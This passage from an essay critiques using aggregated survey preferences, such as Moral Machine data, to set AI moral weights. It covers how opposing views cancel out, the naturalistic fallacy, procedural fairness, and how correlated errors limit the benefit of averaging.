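For every voter, whether the survivors are passengers matters as much as four lives, though voters disagree about which side to favour. In the mean vector, it counts for less than one life because these opposing preferences partly cancel. If the car must kill either two passengers or three pedestrians, the mean vector favours saving the pedestrians by 0.3. The majority would save the passengers, and the minority would save the pedestrians even if there were fewer of them. The mean vector favours the pedestrians because there is one more of them, a difference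 that would not change any voter's choice.

The AMCE has the same weakness. When the two groups are equal in size, these voters save the passengers about 55% of the time. A language model nearly indifferent between passengers and pedestrians would match that figure while disagreeing with all 100 people. Publishing the spread of the weights, or the share of voters on each side, would reveal the split.

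### Whether people's preferences can show what is right

Even a perfectly representative vector would show only what people prefer. Tae Wan Kim, Thomas Donaldson and John Hooker argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that using it to decide what is right commits the naturalistic fallacy of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Saving the young does not become right because most people would do it, just as dishonesty does not become ethical because few people are honest.

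Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject one premise a designer might use to fill the gap, that machines ought to reflect the preferences people show, because most people cheat a little and some societies have practised and condoned slavery. Designers who leave out preferences they consider wrong, as Moral Machine did by omitting race, are applying their own ethical principles and should state and defend them. Calling the weights "utilities" and claiming that the average maximises welfare does not fill the gap either, because utility in utilitarian ethics is something valuable in itself, such as happiness, whereas a fitted weight may reflect a prejudice.

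Kim, Donaldson and Hooker see no fallacy in a vector that only summarises a culture's preferences. The objection therefore applies most strongly to using the vector to decide cases. It applies to measurement only when researchers treat a smaller distance as moral improvement, a tempting step when they call the distance "misalignment". In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik observe that work on aligning AI with human values often relies on combining people's views without saying so.

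One reply is that nothing better is available. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that ethicists have debated the correct principles for centuries without agreeing, but a self-driving car still has to do something when an accident is unavoidable. They suggest that people's combined opinions can be used in place of agreed principles.

This is a reasonable argument for letting people decide, but it justifies the result by the fairness of the procedure, as an election does. The procedure then has to be fair, and Moral Machine visitors never knew they were voting on how cars should behave. The designers also can't avoid making moral choices. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* points out that society has no single combined view to discover. Someone must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and the examples above show that each decision can change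 the answer.

Conitzer and colleagues offer a different reply, that individual moral mistakes may cancel out when people's views are combined. This assumes that moral questions have right answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no principles are available. The reply is easier to accept for careless clicks, because those are mistakes by the voter's own standards.

If a right answer exists and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes it worse. Errors also cancel poorly when they are related. If each person's error in a weight has variance σ² and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then

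variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the errors in people's estimated weights each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average never falls below σ²/10. An average over a million people is therefore no more reliable than an average over ten people with independent errors. If everyone's estimated weight is too high by the same amount, the average is too high by that amount as well.

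Respondents to a moral survey can make the same mistakes for many reasons. People raised in the same society may share its prejudices, and everyone who answers the same question sees the same wording and lacks the same information. Freedman and colleagues, for instance, suggest that whoever sets priorities for a real kidney exchange should hear from experts about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. If most respondents think that outlook is worse than it is, surveying more people will only make the researchers more confident in a weight that is too large.
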